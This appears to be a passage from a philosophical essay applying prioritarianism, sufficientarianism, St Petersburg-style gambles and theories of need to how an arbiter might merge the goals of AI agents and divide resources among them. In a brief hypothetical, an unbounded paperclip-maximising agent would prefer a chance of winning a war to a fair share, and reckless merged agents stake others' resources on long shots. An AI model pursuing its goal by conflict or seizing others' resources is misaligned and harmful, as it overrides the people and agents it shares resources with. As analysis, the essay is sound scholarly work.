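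Stroppa looks for a solution that still applies to individuals. Nozick's example might seem wrong because the monster harms other people and leaves them far worse off than itself. Stroppa removes both features by comparing separate possible worlds. The Monstrous Conclusion is the claim that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one containing a single individual. Nobody is harmed in that world, and with only one individual there is no inequality. Stroppa still finds the conclusion deeply counterintuitive, and shows that most leading theories of population ethics imply it.

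Under Atkinson's formula, whether one person could be well off enough to outweigh many others depends on γ. Comparing populations of different sizes requires choosing a level of well-being at which a life adds nothing to the total, so suppose the arbiter subtracts a constant from g so that a life at well-being 1 counts for zero. The table shows how well off one person would have to be to outweigh 100 people who each have a well-being of 3.

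| γ | Well-being the single person would need |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 201 |
| 1/2 | More than about 5,500 |
| 1 | More than about 5 × 10^47 |
| 2 | No amount is enough |

When γ is 2, a life with well-being w counts for 1 − 1/w, which keeps rising as w increases but never reaches 1. Two people with a well-being of 3 together count for 1.33, which is more than any one person can. The total for many people has no upper limit. Stroppa calls this kind of view Asymptotic Prioritarianism.

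The drawback is what Stroppa calls absolute priority. With γ at 2, raising someone's well-being from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 in moral value. Raising someone already at 2 always adds less than that, even if they become a billion times better off. With γ at 1, a large enough gain to a better-off person can always match the gain to the worse-off one. For example, raising someone from 100 to 200 adds as much as raising someone from 1 to 2.

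Stroppa argues that committed prioritarians already accept something nearly as extreme. If they always accept at least a small loss for the sake of the worse off, then for anyone at any level, there is someone so much better off that giving 100 units of well-being to the first person is better than giving 101 to the second. By the same reasoning, giving 101 units to the second person is better than giving about 102 to a third who is better off still. After 1,389 such steps, 100 units for the first person outweigh more than 100 million for the last.

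This makes absolute priority a smaller step for a prioritarian. But the ceiling also has an effect that Stroppa doesn't discuss. If two linear agents share a stock and one becomes more and more efficient, its share shrinks towards nothing, because a tiny amount is enough to take it close to the ceiling. Atkinson's g has a ceiling only when γ is above 1, which is also when poor converters absorb most of the resources, and other functions with a ceiling behave similarly. So an arbiter that limits the moral value of every life can't also let an extremely efficient agent keep a substantial share.

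A ceiling also does not discourage creating many small agents. Stroppa accepts that adding up lives under Asymptotic Prioritarianism worsens the problem that enough barely worthwhile lives outweigh any population of excellent ones. To address this, Stroppa suggests counting a life as an improvement only if it is better than some minimum. The constant in the example sets such a minimum, so lives below 1 count against a population.

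### Priority that depends on who is irreplaceable

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) answers the utility monster by weighting lives before considering priority. On this view, an agent should value each individual's well-being in proportion to their connectedness, meaning how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, values and relationships they carry. Hendrycks imagines the mayor of Chicago being asked to sell the city's parks to power an AI that turns electricity into euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human's. The mayor should refuse because the AI has no connection to the city.

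If the mayor adds up well-being weighted by connectedness, whoever has the largest product of connectedness and conversion rate still gets everything. A lower weight raises the efficiency a monster needs to get everything, but only a weight of exactly zero rules that out. The weights also reduce the claims of people in need. Hendrycks roughly estimates a person's connectedness to themselves at 0.577 and to a stranger in another country at less than a trillionth.

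In an appendix, Hendrycks gives priority to the worse off by applying a version of Atkinson's formula, with p in place of γ, before multiplying by connectedness. When p is near 0, the result is utilitarian, and as p grows without limit, only the worst off matter. When p is 1, the value of well-being approaches minus infinity as well-being approaches zero. Hendrycks compares this to an absolute right, since no finite gain to people who are well off could make up for destroying someone.

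Hendrycks then suggests giving each individual a separate p based on how hard they would be to replace. A digital clone with a backup would have a p near 0, and a spouse or the last speaker of a language would have a high one. This protects irreplaceable people from very low well-being, but it weakens their claim to anything more. Suppose a clone with a p of 0 and a person with a p of 2 share 1,000 units of resources. They start from zero, are equally connected to the agent making the decision, and gain one unit of well-being from each unit of resources. An extra unit always counts as 1 for the clone and as 1/w² for the person, where w is the person's well-being. These are equal when w is 1, so the best division gives the person one unit and the clone 999.

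Hendrycks's full formula also covers negative well-being, and it replaces w with w + 1 so that it is defined at zero. This removes the infinite penalty that made the logarithm resemble an absolute right. With this change, the person in the clone example gets nothing.

The change also makes the division depend on the overall size of the well-being numbers. With p set to 1 for both, the two agents from the first table, whose conversion rates are 1,000 and 1, get almost exactly 500 units each. If the arbiter divides every well-being number by 1,000, the more efficient agent gets 999.5 units, and if it divides them by 1,000 again, that agent gets everything. Under Atkinson's own formula, rescaling everyone's well-being by the same factor doesn't change the division.

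Hendrycks leaves the priority formula optional, partly because resources already do more good for people who have little. That reason doesn't apply to agents whose utility is linear in resources, so any priority for the worse off among them has to come from the concave moral weighting g.

### Is the choice of g arbitrary?

Utilitarians can object that prioritarianism is a family of views, one for each g. The idea that the worse off matter more doesn't settle how much more, so the choice of γ may determine the outcome. The choice matters less among people. If one person gets twice as much good from resources as another, changing γ from 1/2 to 2 reduces the more efficient recipient's share from 67% to 41%. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, the same change reduces it from 99.9% to 3.1%. If it is a billion to one, even a change from 0.9 to 1.1 reduces the share from 91% to 13%.

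A prioritarian can reply that γ = 0 is also a choice. One axiom that leads to utilitarianism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that when two people's interests conflict, the larger gain should win, whoever receives it. Prioritarians see no more reason to accept that axiom than utilitarians see to accept the transfer condition.

Prioritarians also have arguments for making g concave. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, for example, treats each person as having a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. If two people stand to gain equally, a difference in their levels of well-being could make one claim stronger, and it would be odd if the better-off person had the stronger one. This supports a concave g but doesn't determine how sharply g should bend.

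If multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number should never change the ranking, only Atkinson's formula is left, and the arbiter has a single number, γ, to choose. Judgements about particular cases could then settle it. For example, Parfit's two children have well-being of 25 and 9 in the suburbs, and 20 and 10 in the city. Atkinson's formula ranks the city higher only if γ is above about 1.9. At that value, the efficient agent in the first table gets less than 4% of the stock, which someone who thinks the city is clearly right may be unwilling to accept.

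One solution is to move the zero point. Suppose a life at 8 on Parfit's scale is worth nothing. The children's well-being is then 17 and 1 in the suburbs, and 12 and 2 in the city. A γ of 1 now favours the city, because the product of the two numbers is 24 there and 17 in the suburbs. So we can't use a judgement about one case to determine γ unless we already know where zero is.

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism at all. If g is the square root, one could say that a person's true well-being is the square root of the original number. Adding up the new numbers without weighting then gives the same ranking as the prioritarian formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prioritarians reply that a measure of well-being must be plausible on independent grounds and may not be adjusted to produce a preferred ranking.

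People's health, their pain and how they compare different lives give some independent evidence of their well-being. Such evidence is much harder to find for C. Suppose one arbiter says that C's well-being equals its number of units and applies a square root as the moral weighting, while another says that C's well-being is the square root of that number and adds it up without weighting. Both would give C the same share. Unless C's well-being could be measured separately from its goal, it isn't clear that the arbiters disagree about anything.

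## Gambles: small chances of enormous outcomes

In every division so far, the arbiter knew the size of the stock. In practice an arbiter would have to act without knowing how much there is to get, and an agent with no ceiling then causes a new problem. C might never obtain more than a modest amount, but the larger amounts it could conceivably obtain still count in the sum.

### A's ten units against one chance in a billion

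Suppose C's conversion rate stays at 0.001 whatever happens, and the merged agent can spend A's 10 units on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 10^13 units for C. Success would add 10 billion points to C's score, so the expected gain is 10 points. Fully satisfying A is worth only 1 point, so the merged agent spends A's units on the project. It would go ahead even if the project used up all 1,000 units, because the best certain division of them scores only 2.89. All three agents would then almost certainly be left with nothing.

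A unit still does a hundred times as much for A as for C. This was enough to favour A when the arbiter was only dividing existing units, but each unit put into the project gives C an expected 1,000 units. Giving C less weight only raises the prize needed for the project to outweigh satisfying A. If C counted for a millionth as much, a prize of more than 10^18 units would still be enough.

The resources anyone can reach may well be finite, but this protects A only if the merged agent is certain of the limit, and it could hardly be certain that present physics is right about how much there is to reach. Its choices therefore depend on how fast its probabilities fall as the possible stock grows. If each tenfold larger stock is a twentieth as likely as the one before, each adds half as much to C's expected score, and the agent's choices depend mostly on ordinary amounts. If each is a fifth as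 likely, each adds twice as much as the one before, and the agent's choices depend mostly on the largest stocks it can conceive of. So to predict a system's choices, one would need to know both that its goal is linear and what probabilities it assigns to things nobody has ever observed.

A zero-one scale that covers every possible outcome would stop this, since a one-in-a-billion chance of the largest prize would then be worth only a billionth of a point. But, as already described, the more C could conceivably have, the less each ordinary unit counts for C on such a scale.

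### The St Petersburg game

The standard example of this problem is nearly three centuries old. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out the expected winnings:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

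The sum grows without limit, so a player who values money linearly should pay any price to play. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25. The game is named after the St Petersburg Academy, which published Daniel Bernoulli's discussion of it in 1738.

If a prize's utility is its logarithm, as Bernoulli proposed, the original game is worth the same as $4 for certain. But an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a game with prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, each the square of the one before. The logarithm of the prize doubles each time, so the expected utility is again infinite. The organiser can build such a game for any unbounded utility function, because there is always a prize with twice the utility of the last, but not for a bounded one.

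An infinite sum is strange, but it isn't obviously a reason to call the player irrational. Russell and Isaacs (2020) look for such a reason in *Infinite Prospects*. Their character Lin values money as C values units. If the game stops after n tosses, it is worth exactly $n to her, and the full game is better than every shortened one, so she values a ticket for it above any sum of money. But the game always pays a finite sum, so anything Lin values above every finite sum would be better than every possible payout, and therefore better than the ticket. No possible outcome has the same value as the ticket, so it has no fair price.

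Lin then loses money in a way she could have foreseen. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket for a second game, played with another coin, in exchange for her ticket. She spends $50 travelling to make the swap. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still unplayed, so she values it above $116, and she goes home $50 poorer. She would have turned down the swap whatever the other ticket had won. In a variant, she pays $50 to avoid hearing a result. She would also have to reject the advice of a friend who shared all her beliefs and values but had learned how one of the games turned out.

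Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose you are about to learn the answer to a question, and whatever the answer is, you will think option X at least as good as option Y. The principle requires you to think so already, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. The statistician Leonard Savage made the version for finitely many answers a foundation of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite version, such as not paying for plans you will foreseeably abandon, support the infinite version equally well, so people who accept them in one case should accept them in the other. They don't claim that the reasons are beyond dispute.

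No unbounded utility function whose values are real numbers can satisfy the principle. However, the principle only forbids gains that keep doubling forever, so it allows some infinite differences in value. For example, an agent could value a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park, and so prefer any chance of the first to a certainty of the second. If an arbiter put A's and B's satisfaction infinitely above anything C could gain, C's gambles would never take a unit from A. But C's part of the ranking would still be unbounded, so the merged agent would make Lin's mistakes with whatever C received.

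Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane describe another problem in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. For gambles like the St Petersburg game, a person whose prices are coherent in the sense used by the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti can't always be indifferent between gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. That conflicts with the usual form of expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by their prizes and probabilities alone.

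The forum post *utility need not be bounded* argues that the fault lies in how standard axiom systems handle infinite games, not in unbounded goals. It proposes a change to Savage's axioms that allows unbounded preferences as well as every preference the original axioms allowed. If the proposal works, Lin may be rational. That wouldn't help A, though, because the project that took A's units was a single gamble with two possible results, not an infinite game.

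### Tiny chances without infinite games

Finite gambles are enough to make the case against unbounded goals. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe someone who is about to die and has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 99.9%. Next he offers 100 years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999. Each offer looks much better than the last. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

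Any way of ranking gambles therefore has at least one of three faults:

- It is reckless, preferring a tiny chance of some enormous gain to any certain good, however large.
- It is timid, sometimes refusing to accept a slightly lower probability for any increase in the prize, however great.
- It is not transitive, so that X can be better than Y and Y better than Z without X being better than Z.

An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit. It will then give up a certain good for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize worth more than a million times as much, and such a prize always exists. Recklessness also causes trouble outside expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless ranking either places some gamble above every one of its possible outcomes or violates the more basic rule that one gamble is at least as good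 as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

They also consider people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and their argument carries over to merging. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined utility function is a weighted sum. If one part of the sum is unbounded, the whole sum is unbounded, however small that part's weight, unless another part falls as fast as the unbounded part rises. A and B have ceilings, so they can't cancel C in this way, and merging with C makes the whole agent reckless.

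A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite prize to every finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is unattainable. They can build a utopia or keep looking for an infinite payoff. Reckless descendants would devote nearly all their resources to the search and continue as evidence against it grew, because the evidence would never make them completely certain that it would fail.

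### What a ceiling costs

The devil's customer stops swapping early if the value they place on extra years has an upper limit. Suppose x extra years are worth x/(x + 100) to them, which approaches 1 without reaching it. They accept the first five swaps and hold a ticket with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. After that, no number of years would persuade them to multiply the chance by 0.999 again, which many people would also find unreasonable.

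Beckstead and Thomas argue that the refusal is hard to defend even when the prize was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Replacing it with a plan that has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999 seems a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After a thousand changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% must reject at least one of the changes.

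A ceiling also makes the value of an action depend on things the action can't affect. If happy civilisations in remote galaxies had already brought the world close to the greatest possible value, ending extreme poverty here would add almost nothing. The same would happen to C if its goal were 1 − e^(−0.01x), with x counting every unit that serves the goal anywhere. If we discovered that 1,000 distant units were already serving C's goal, each new unit would be worth 22,000 times less, and C would drop down the queue.

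A ceiling doesn't get rid of long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations falsified the records to hide a terrible past. If the records are true, the world is near the ceiling and nothing people do now matters much. If they are false, a small benefit matters a good deal. So an act that helps a few people only if the records are false could be better than one that helps everyone only if they are true. The car-painting AI that spends everything on checking the car is a similar case.

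Russell and Isaacs also take these objections seriously. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who points out that if utility has a ceiling, there must be some future date such that you should give up a thousand years of bliss beginning then for a Snickers bar today. Although they make a strong case for their principle, they admit that they aren't sure what to think. They also distrust gut reactions to huge numbers, citing an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

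The most persuasive of these examples are about lives and happiness, where it seems wrong to say that the next person matters less because there are already so many. That reaction is much weaker for an unfeeling optimiser that wants paperclips. What an arbiter loses by putting a ceiling on such an agent's part of the merged objective is the agent's consent. By C's own reckoning, the project is worth 10,000 units, ten times the stock that the three agents are dividing. C would rather have a 10% chance of winning a war, after which it could run the project itself, than 890 units for certain and no project. (A ceiling that training has put into the goal itself doesn't have this drawback.)

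The arbiter could instead leave C's goal alone and ignore very small probabilities. But it is hard to say what counts as one outcome. Ten more years of life is a single outcome if we describe it that way, and countless outcomes, each of tiny probability, if we distinguish every way those years could go. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring the extreme ends of the whole range of results instead. But an agent that ignores the top 0.001% of the range would still prefer a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize to any given certain good. Close to the threshold, a chance of creating 10^80 good lives would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one. Giving small probabilities less weight, without ignoring them, doesn't help, because a large enough prize makes up for any reduction.

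### Does priority to the worse off tame C's gambles?

A prioritarian gives less weight to C's later gains, through the concave function g, but whether this makes enormous prizes unimportant depends on where in the calculation g is applied. Suppose C starts with nothing, each unit gives it one unit of well-being, and g is the square root. C must choose between 100 units for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of 10^9 units. It prefers the gamble, which has an expected value of 1,000 units.

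Ex post prioritarianism applies g to each individual's well-being in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. The certain 100 units count for 10. The gamble counts for √(10^9) × 0.000001, or about 0.03, so the arbiter refuses it. Ex ante prioritarianism calculates each individual's expected well-being first and then applies g. The certain units still count for 10, but the gamble counts for √1,000, or about 31.6, so the arbiter accepts it.

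Both results are uncomfortable. The ex post arbiter refuses the gamble, overruling C about a choice that affects nobody else. The ex ante arbiter does as C wishes, and so lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes determine its choice. The table shows how large the prize has to be before each arbiter prefers the one-in-a-million chance.

| Function g | Ex post: prize must exceed | Ex ante: prize must exceed |
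|---|---|---|
| w (no priority) | 10^8 units | 10^8 units |
| √w | 10^14 units | 10^8 units |
| log(1 + w) | A number about two million digits long | 10^8 units |
| w/(1 + w) (has a ceiling) | No prize is enough | 10^8 units |

When only C is affected, g makes no difference to the ex ante arbiter, because a larger expected well-being always gives a larger g. A more sharply curved g makes the ex post arbiter less willing to accept small chances of enormous prizes, but only a g with a ceiling makes it immune to them. If g is the square root, the original St Petersburg game is worth the same as about 5.8 units for certain. But if the prizes are 4^n units with probability 2^−n, the square root of each prize is 2^n, so every term of the sum is again 1 and the total is infinite. For any g without a ceiling, some series of prizes gives an infinite total.

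Ex post priority gives A similar protection. If g is the square root, C's one-in-a-billion chance of 10^13 units adds only about 0.0001 to the ex post total, while A's loss subtracts 1. The ex post arbiter would give up A's satisfaction only if the prize were at least about 10^21 units. The ex ante arbiter would give it up for 10^13, because the chance raises C's expected well-being from 0.89 to 10.89, and the square root of that from 0.94 to 3.30.

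Even a ceiling on g doesn't fully protect A from the ex ante arbiter. With g(w) = w/(1 + w), satisfying A counts for 0.5, while raising C's expected well-being without limit would add up to about 0.53. A prize three and a half times as large, at the same odds, is enough for the arbiter to favour C. The probability of the prize still has no lower limit, because g limits only how much C's expected well-being counts, and a large enough prize can raise that expectation to any level, however small the chance of winning it.

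An ex ante arbiter can also give C lower priority because of a prize C will almost certainly never get. If the project needs no resources and C has the chance anyway, C's expected well-being is 10.89, the highest of the three. Under the square root, C's next gain then counts for about 3.5 times less than it would without that chance.

### Arguments for each version

The two versions also disagree about gambles with smaller prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people, Carlie and Dave. Under one plan, a coin flip decides which of them has a life at a well-being level of 80 and which has a life at 20. Under the other, both have a life at 50 for certain.

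The case for ex post prioritarianism is that the certain plan turns out better however the coin lands. A prioritarian prefers 50 for each person to 80 for one and 20 for the other, whoever gets the 80. If a plan will turn out better in every possible state of the world, it is strange to deny that it is the better plan. The Encyclopedia calls the principle that such a plan is better State Dominance. Ex post prioritarianism satisfies this principle because it ranks plans by the expected moral value of their outcomes.

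The case for ex ante prioritarianism is that both people expect 50 under either plan, so neither has any reason to prefer the certain one. If the certain level is slightly lower, both have a reason to prefer the coin. With the square root, the ex post arbiter would still impose any certain level between 45 and 50, against the interests of both. This violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a plan is better if it is better in prospect for somebody and worse for nobody. No prioritarian rule can satisfy both principles.

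Ex Ante Pareto has practical force for agents who are deciding whether to merge, because each of them has to agree. If Carlie and Dave were two AI systems, both would reject a merged objective that gave each of them 46 when another design gave each an expected 50. A benevolent planner or outside arbiter who imposes a division doesn't need their agreement and can follow State Dominance instead. But the ex ante rule is inconsistent over time. If two equally placed agents both want an indivisible object, the rule favours tossing a coin, because √0.5 + √0.5 is more than √1 + √0. Once the coin has landed, one agent is certain to get the object and the other has no chance of it, so the same calculation favours another toss.

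The Encyclopedia describes a third rule, which replaces each outcome with the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. For Carlie and Dave, the coin flip is worth 45. When C is the only agent, each outcome's equivalent level is C's own well-being, so the rule accepts the one-in-a-million gamble. But if there are also nine other agents who each have a well-being of 100 whatever C does, the certain 100 units score 100 and the gamble scores about 91. The rule then refuses the gamble, even though it doesn't affect those nine agents.

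Pakaslahti (2014), in *The Rejection of Prioritarianism*, rejects both main versions of the view. His objections to the ex post version concern Pareto principles and trade-offs within a single life, and his objections to the ex ante version concern dominance and people who may never exist. He assumes that expected utility theory is the right account of rational choice and grants that much of his argument could weaken without it. Utilitarians add that a plain sum of well-being satisfies both State Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto. But when the sum includes C, this is the same rule that traded A's satisfaction for one chance in a billion.

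All these arguments assume that a gamble is as good for someone as their expected well-being. Prioritarians can instead say that a gamble's value to a person is the expected value of g applied to their well-being, and ex post prioritarianism then satisfies both State Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto. But this brings back the original problem with C. C chooses between gambles by their expected number of units. If those choices also follow the expected square root of its well-being, its well-being must rise with the square of its units, and taking the square root gives the number of units again. The arbiter is then adding up C's units without any ceiling, as before, and A loses its 10.

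## Need as avoiding harm, and whether artificial agents have such needs

Priority to the worse off did not protect A, because nothing stops C's well-being from rising. Need seems to offer better protection, since a diabetic with enough insulin doesn't need more. But in one ordinary sense of the word, a paperclip maximiser needs metal and will never have enough. So an arbiter who wants to favour the needy has to decide which sense of need counts, and whether a machine can have needs in that sense.

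### Matches, medicine and an adequate life

Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, distinguishes goal needs from welfare needs. A goal need is a need for something that would promote an aim, as a smoker needs a match to light a cigarette. A welfare need is a need for something that promotes a minimum quality of life, such as a toothbrush or a friend. Goal needs carry no moral weight of their own. An arsonist also needs a match, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out, this is no reason to give him one.

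The philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that all needs work the same way as the arsonist's. "She needs food" is short for "she needs food in order to do something", so the only interesting question is whether that purpose is worthwhile. David Wiggins replied in *Claims of Need* that in cases like hunger, the word "need" already includes the purpose. A starving person must have food to avoid harm, and avoiding harm isn't a goal she happens to have chosen. Wiggins gave most moral importance to what he called vital needs. A need is vital when going without the thing does the person real harm, nobody can easily change the fact that they need it, and little else will do in its place. The need for insulin, for example, meets all three conditions.

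Harry Frankfurt, in *Necessity and Desire* (1984), asked how much control people have over the desires behind their needs. Someone who needs a ticket only because she wants to see a film could give up that desire, so going without the ticket does her no harm in the relevant sense. An addict can't give up the desire for a drug, and a sick person needs medicine whatever he wants. Frankfurt held that both are harmed if they go without, and that only needs like theirs have the special moral force people attach to the word "need".

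Need can also mean whatever would bring someone up to an adequate level, though philosophers disagree about how high that level is. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that people need what they require to flourish, while accounts of vital need usually set a lower bar. Colton places it where life is going well, partly because we ask about a friend's unmet needs when we hear that she isn't quite doing well, and stop asking when we hear that she is. Avoiding harm doesn't always mean reaching the adequate level. A drug that turns agony into an ache leaves the patient far below any adequate level, but she still needed it. Colton allows for this by requiring only that, for some stretch of time, meeting a need makes life better and closer to the adequate level than it would otherwise have been.

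Wiggins's test also has difficulty with substitutes. Under the test, you need a thing if you have it in every realistic future in which you escape harm. Colton imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire would save her, and so would warm clothes or a dune buggy, so none of them appears in every future in which she survives. Yet we would ordinarily say that she needs each of them. Colton therefore compares how a person's life would go with the thing and without it. This comparison also suits machines better, because engineers can usually keep a machine from harm in several ways.

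### Needs that someone can meet in full

Needs that rest on harm or on an adequate level have an upper limit by definition. Once someone is safe from harm, another unit of resources may still do them good, but they don't need it to avoid harm. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) similarly distinguishes satiable principles, which people can fulfil completely, from insatiable ones, which can always be satisfied to a higher degree. Raz thought that the principle of making people happy is satiable and that the principle of maximising pleasure is not. He claimed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. The prioritarian formula is insatiable, and so fails Raz's test, because C's next unit always adds something to the total.

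Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, objects that Raz later weakened this position. Raz considered a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers or two, and argued that there is reason to save all five, so the lifeguard should come as close as possible by saving the three. Edward replies that the obvious motive for insisting on satiable principles is that we ought to do only what we can, and that anyone who accepts demands nobody can meet has lost this motive. The objection works against that motive but does much less to undermine the distinction between satiable and insatiable principles, because the demand to save five swimmers has an end point even if this lifeguard can't reach it.

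The lifeguard's case also shows how meeting a finite need can take more resources than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that needs are "bottomless pits". Even in rich countries, health services can't meet every medical need, and each new treatment adds to what they could do. One patient's need may be finite and still cost more than the whole budget to meet.

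### Absolute priority below a threshold

The sufficiency view uses the adequate level as a rule for dividing resources. In its best-known statement, *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Frankfurt argued that if everyone had enough, it would be of "no moral consequence" that some had more. For him, having enough money meant being content with what one has, or being in a position where contentment would be reasonable. In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021), Timmer reduces the view to the claim that benefits below some threshold take priority over benefits of the same kind above it, for reasons that don't depend on any further goal.

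One way to make this exact is to add up how far everyone falls short. If s is the threshold and w1, w2 and so on are people's levels of well-being, then

shortfall = max(s − w1, 0) + max(s − w2, 0) + …

An arbiter who gives absolute priority to people below the threshold chooses the outcome with the smallest shortfall and considers anything else only to break a tie. Suppose the threshold s is 10. If three people are at 10 each, there is no shortfall. If they are at 9, 1,000 and 1,000, the shortfall is 1. The arbiter therefore prefers the equal outcome, and would still prefer it if the two people at 1,000 were in the billions instead.

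Other versions count how many people reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a medicine could raise one patient from 9 to 10 or another from 2 to 8. An arbiter who maximises the number of people at the threshold treats the first patient, while one who minimises the shortfall treats the second. Counting people tends to favour those already close to the threshold, which is a strange way to respond to need. Timmer holds that sufficientarians must care both about benefiting people below the threshold and about getting them to it, and must specify which matters more when the two conflict.

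Karl Widerquist's *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* describes a problem with absolute priority. Rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below the threshold. If no benefit above it can ever outweigh a small benefit below it, society must devote everything it can spare to harder and harder cases, and nobody ends up with more than the minimum. In the running example, suppose an agent F has real needs and A, B and C have only wants. If F would need 5,000 units to reach an adequate level, and each unit brings it slightly closer, F gets all 1,000 units and still falls far short.

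An arbiter can avoid this bottomless pit by giving the needy extra weight that other claims can sometimes outweigh. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, requires only "at least some priority" for people below the threshold, and Timmer counts weighted versions as fully sufficientarian. Suppose F scores 1 at the adequate level, so that each unit adds 0.0002, and gains below the threshold count six times as much. A unit given to F is then worth 0.0012, against 0.001 for C, so A and B get their 110 units and F gets the other 890. If such gains count only four times as much, a unit given to F is worth 0.0008 and C gets the 890. The weighted rule therefore makes the allocation depend on C's conversion rate again, which absolute priority did not.

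### Inequality among people who all have enough

The most common objection concerns what happens above the threshold. Paula Casal, whose 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* set the terms of the modern debate, separates a positive thesis, that it matters for people to have enough, from a negative one, that once they do, no further rules of distribution apply. Frankfurt mainly argued that poverty harms people because they have too little, not because others have more. Casal agrees that having enough matters but replies that this doesn't show that inequality above the threshold is harmless. If two people both have just enough and someone finds another 100 units, the negative thesis gives no reason to prefer 50 each to 100 for one of them. Many people would think the split matters, especially if neither has done anything to deserve more.

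Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, responds by giving up the negative thesis. He holds that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for everyone, and that once people have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further change in kind, though they might still include fairness. *Why not More Equality?* describes this position as agnostic about the remaining inequalities, whereas Frankfurt was indifferent to them. Timmer similarly allows any distributive rule above the threshold, including equal shares or utilitarianism.

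This seems a good answer to Casal, although it makes the theory less complete, because a sufficiency view like Shields's doesn't specify how to divide the surplus once everyone has enough. That may be an advantage for a merged objective, because the arbiter can meet needs first and then divide the rest by whichever method the parties accept, such as the filling rule or Nash's bargaining solution.

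### When a machine could be harmed

Philosophers' lists of human needs don't help much in working out what machines need. David Braybrooke counts something as a basic need if people couldn't act as citizens, parents, householders and workers without it. An AI system may do a worker's job, but it can't be a parent. Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from physical health and autonomy (the mental competence to deliberate and choose) and go on to protective housing and safe childbirth. Software might have something like autonomy in that sense, but the other needs on their list are bodily. An arbiter deciding what a machine needs has to go back to the idea of harm. Colton deliberately leaves open whether a good life consists in flourishing, pleasure or something else, so the structure of welfare need could in principle fit any being whose life can go well or badly.

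Machines can have goal needs, since anything with a goal needs whatever the goal requires. An agent with no well-being has only needs of this sort. It can sound as if it has others, because we also use the word "need" for things with no interests. We say that a car needs oil or a server needs cooling, but those needs belong to the people who want the car or server to run. Colton makes the same point about an employee who "needs firing", where the need is clearly not the employee's.

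Whether an artificial agent has well-being depends on which account of well-being is correct:

- **Goal satisfaction alone.** Economists often equate being better off with getting what one prefers, and add no further condition. On this account, almost any system with a goal has well-being.
- **Satisfaction plus endorsement or feeling.** The philosopher James Griffin counted only informed desires, which a person would have if they understood their objects. L. W. Sumner required people to endorse their own lives, on the basis of good information and values that are really their own. Others require that the person feel something when the desire succeeds.
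- **Conscious experience.** Jeremy Bentham identified well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain. Peter Singer argues that a being that can't suffer or enjoy anything has no interests at all.

The middle position contains two different tests for a machine: whether it can review its goals and approve of them, and whether it can feel satisfaction. A system that isn't conscious might be able to pass the first, but it is hard to see how it could pass the second.

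| Case | Goal satisfaction alone | Endorsement or feeling also required | Conscious experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip maximiser short of metal | Worse off, but no level marks the start of harm | Worse off only if it endorses its goal or feels the lack | Unharmed if it feels nothing |
| An agent that loses power | Harmed if its goal fails as a result | Harmed if a goal it endorses fails, or if it feels the loss | Harmed if it loses good experiences |
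| An agent that suffers when interrupted | Harmed if it wants not to suffer, or if its goal fails | Harmed if it rejects the suffering or feels it as bad | Harmed, whatever its goals |

The paperclip maximiser is most easily credited with well-being if well-being is the satisfaction of informed desires. Even on this account, more metal is only a benefit to it. To show that the maximiser needs the metal, we would have to identify an amount below which it suffers harm, and its goal contains no such amount. The account also weakens the idea of need in general. Griffin imagined scholars who would rather extend their library than buy exercise equipment for their health. On this account, the scholars should get the library, although only the equipment answers a need, so a need has no special claim over a strong wish.

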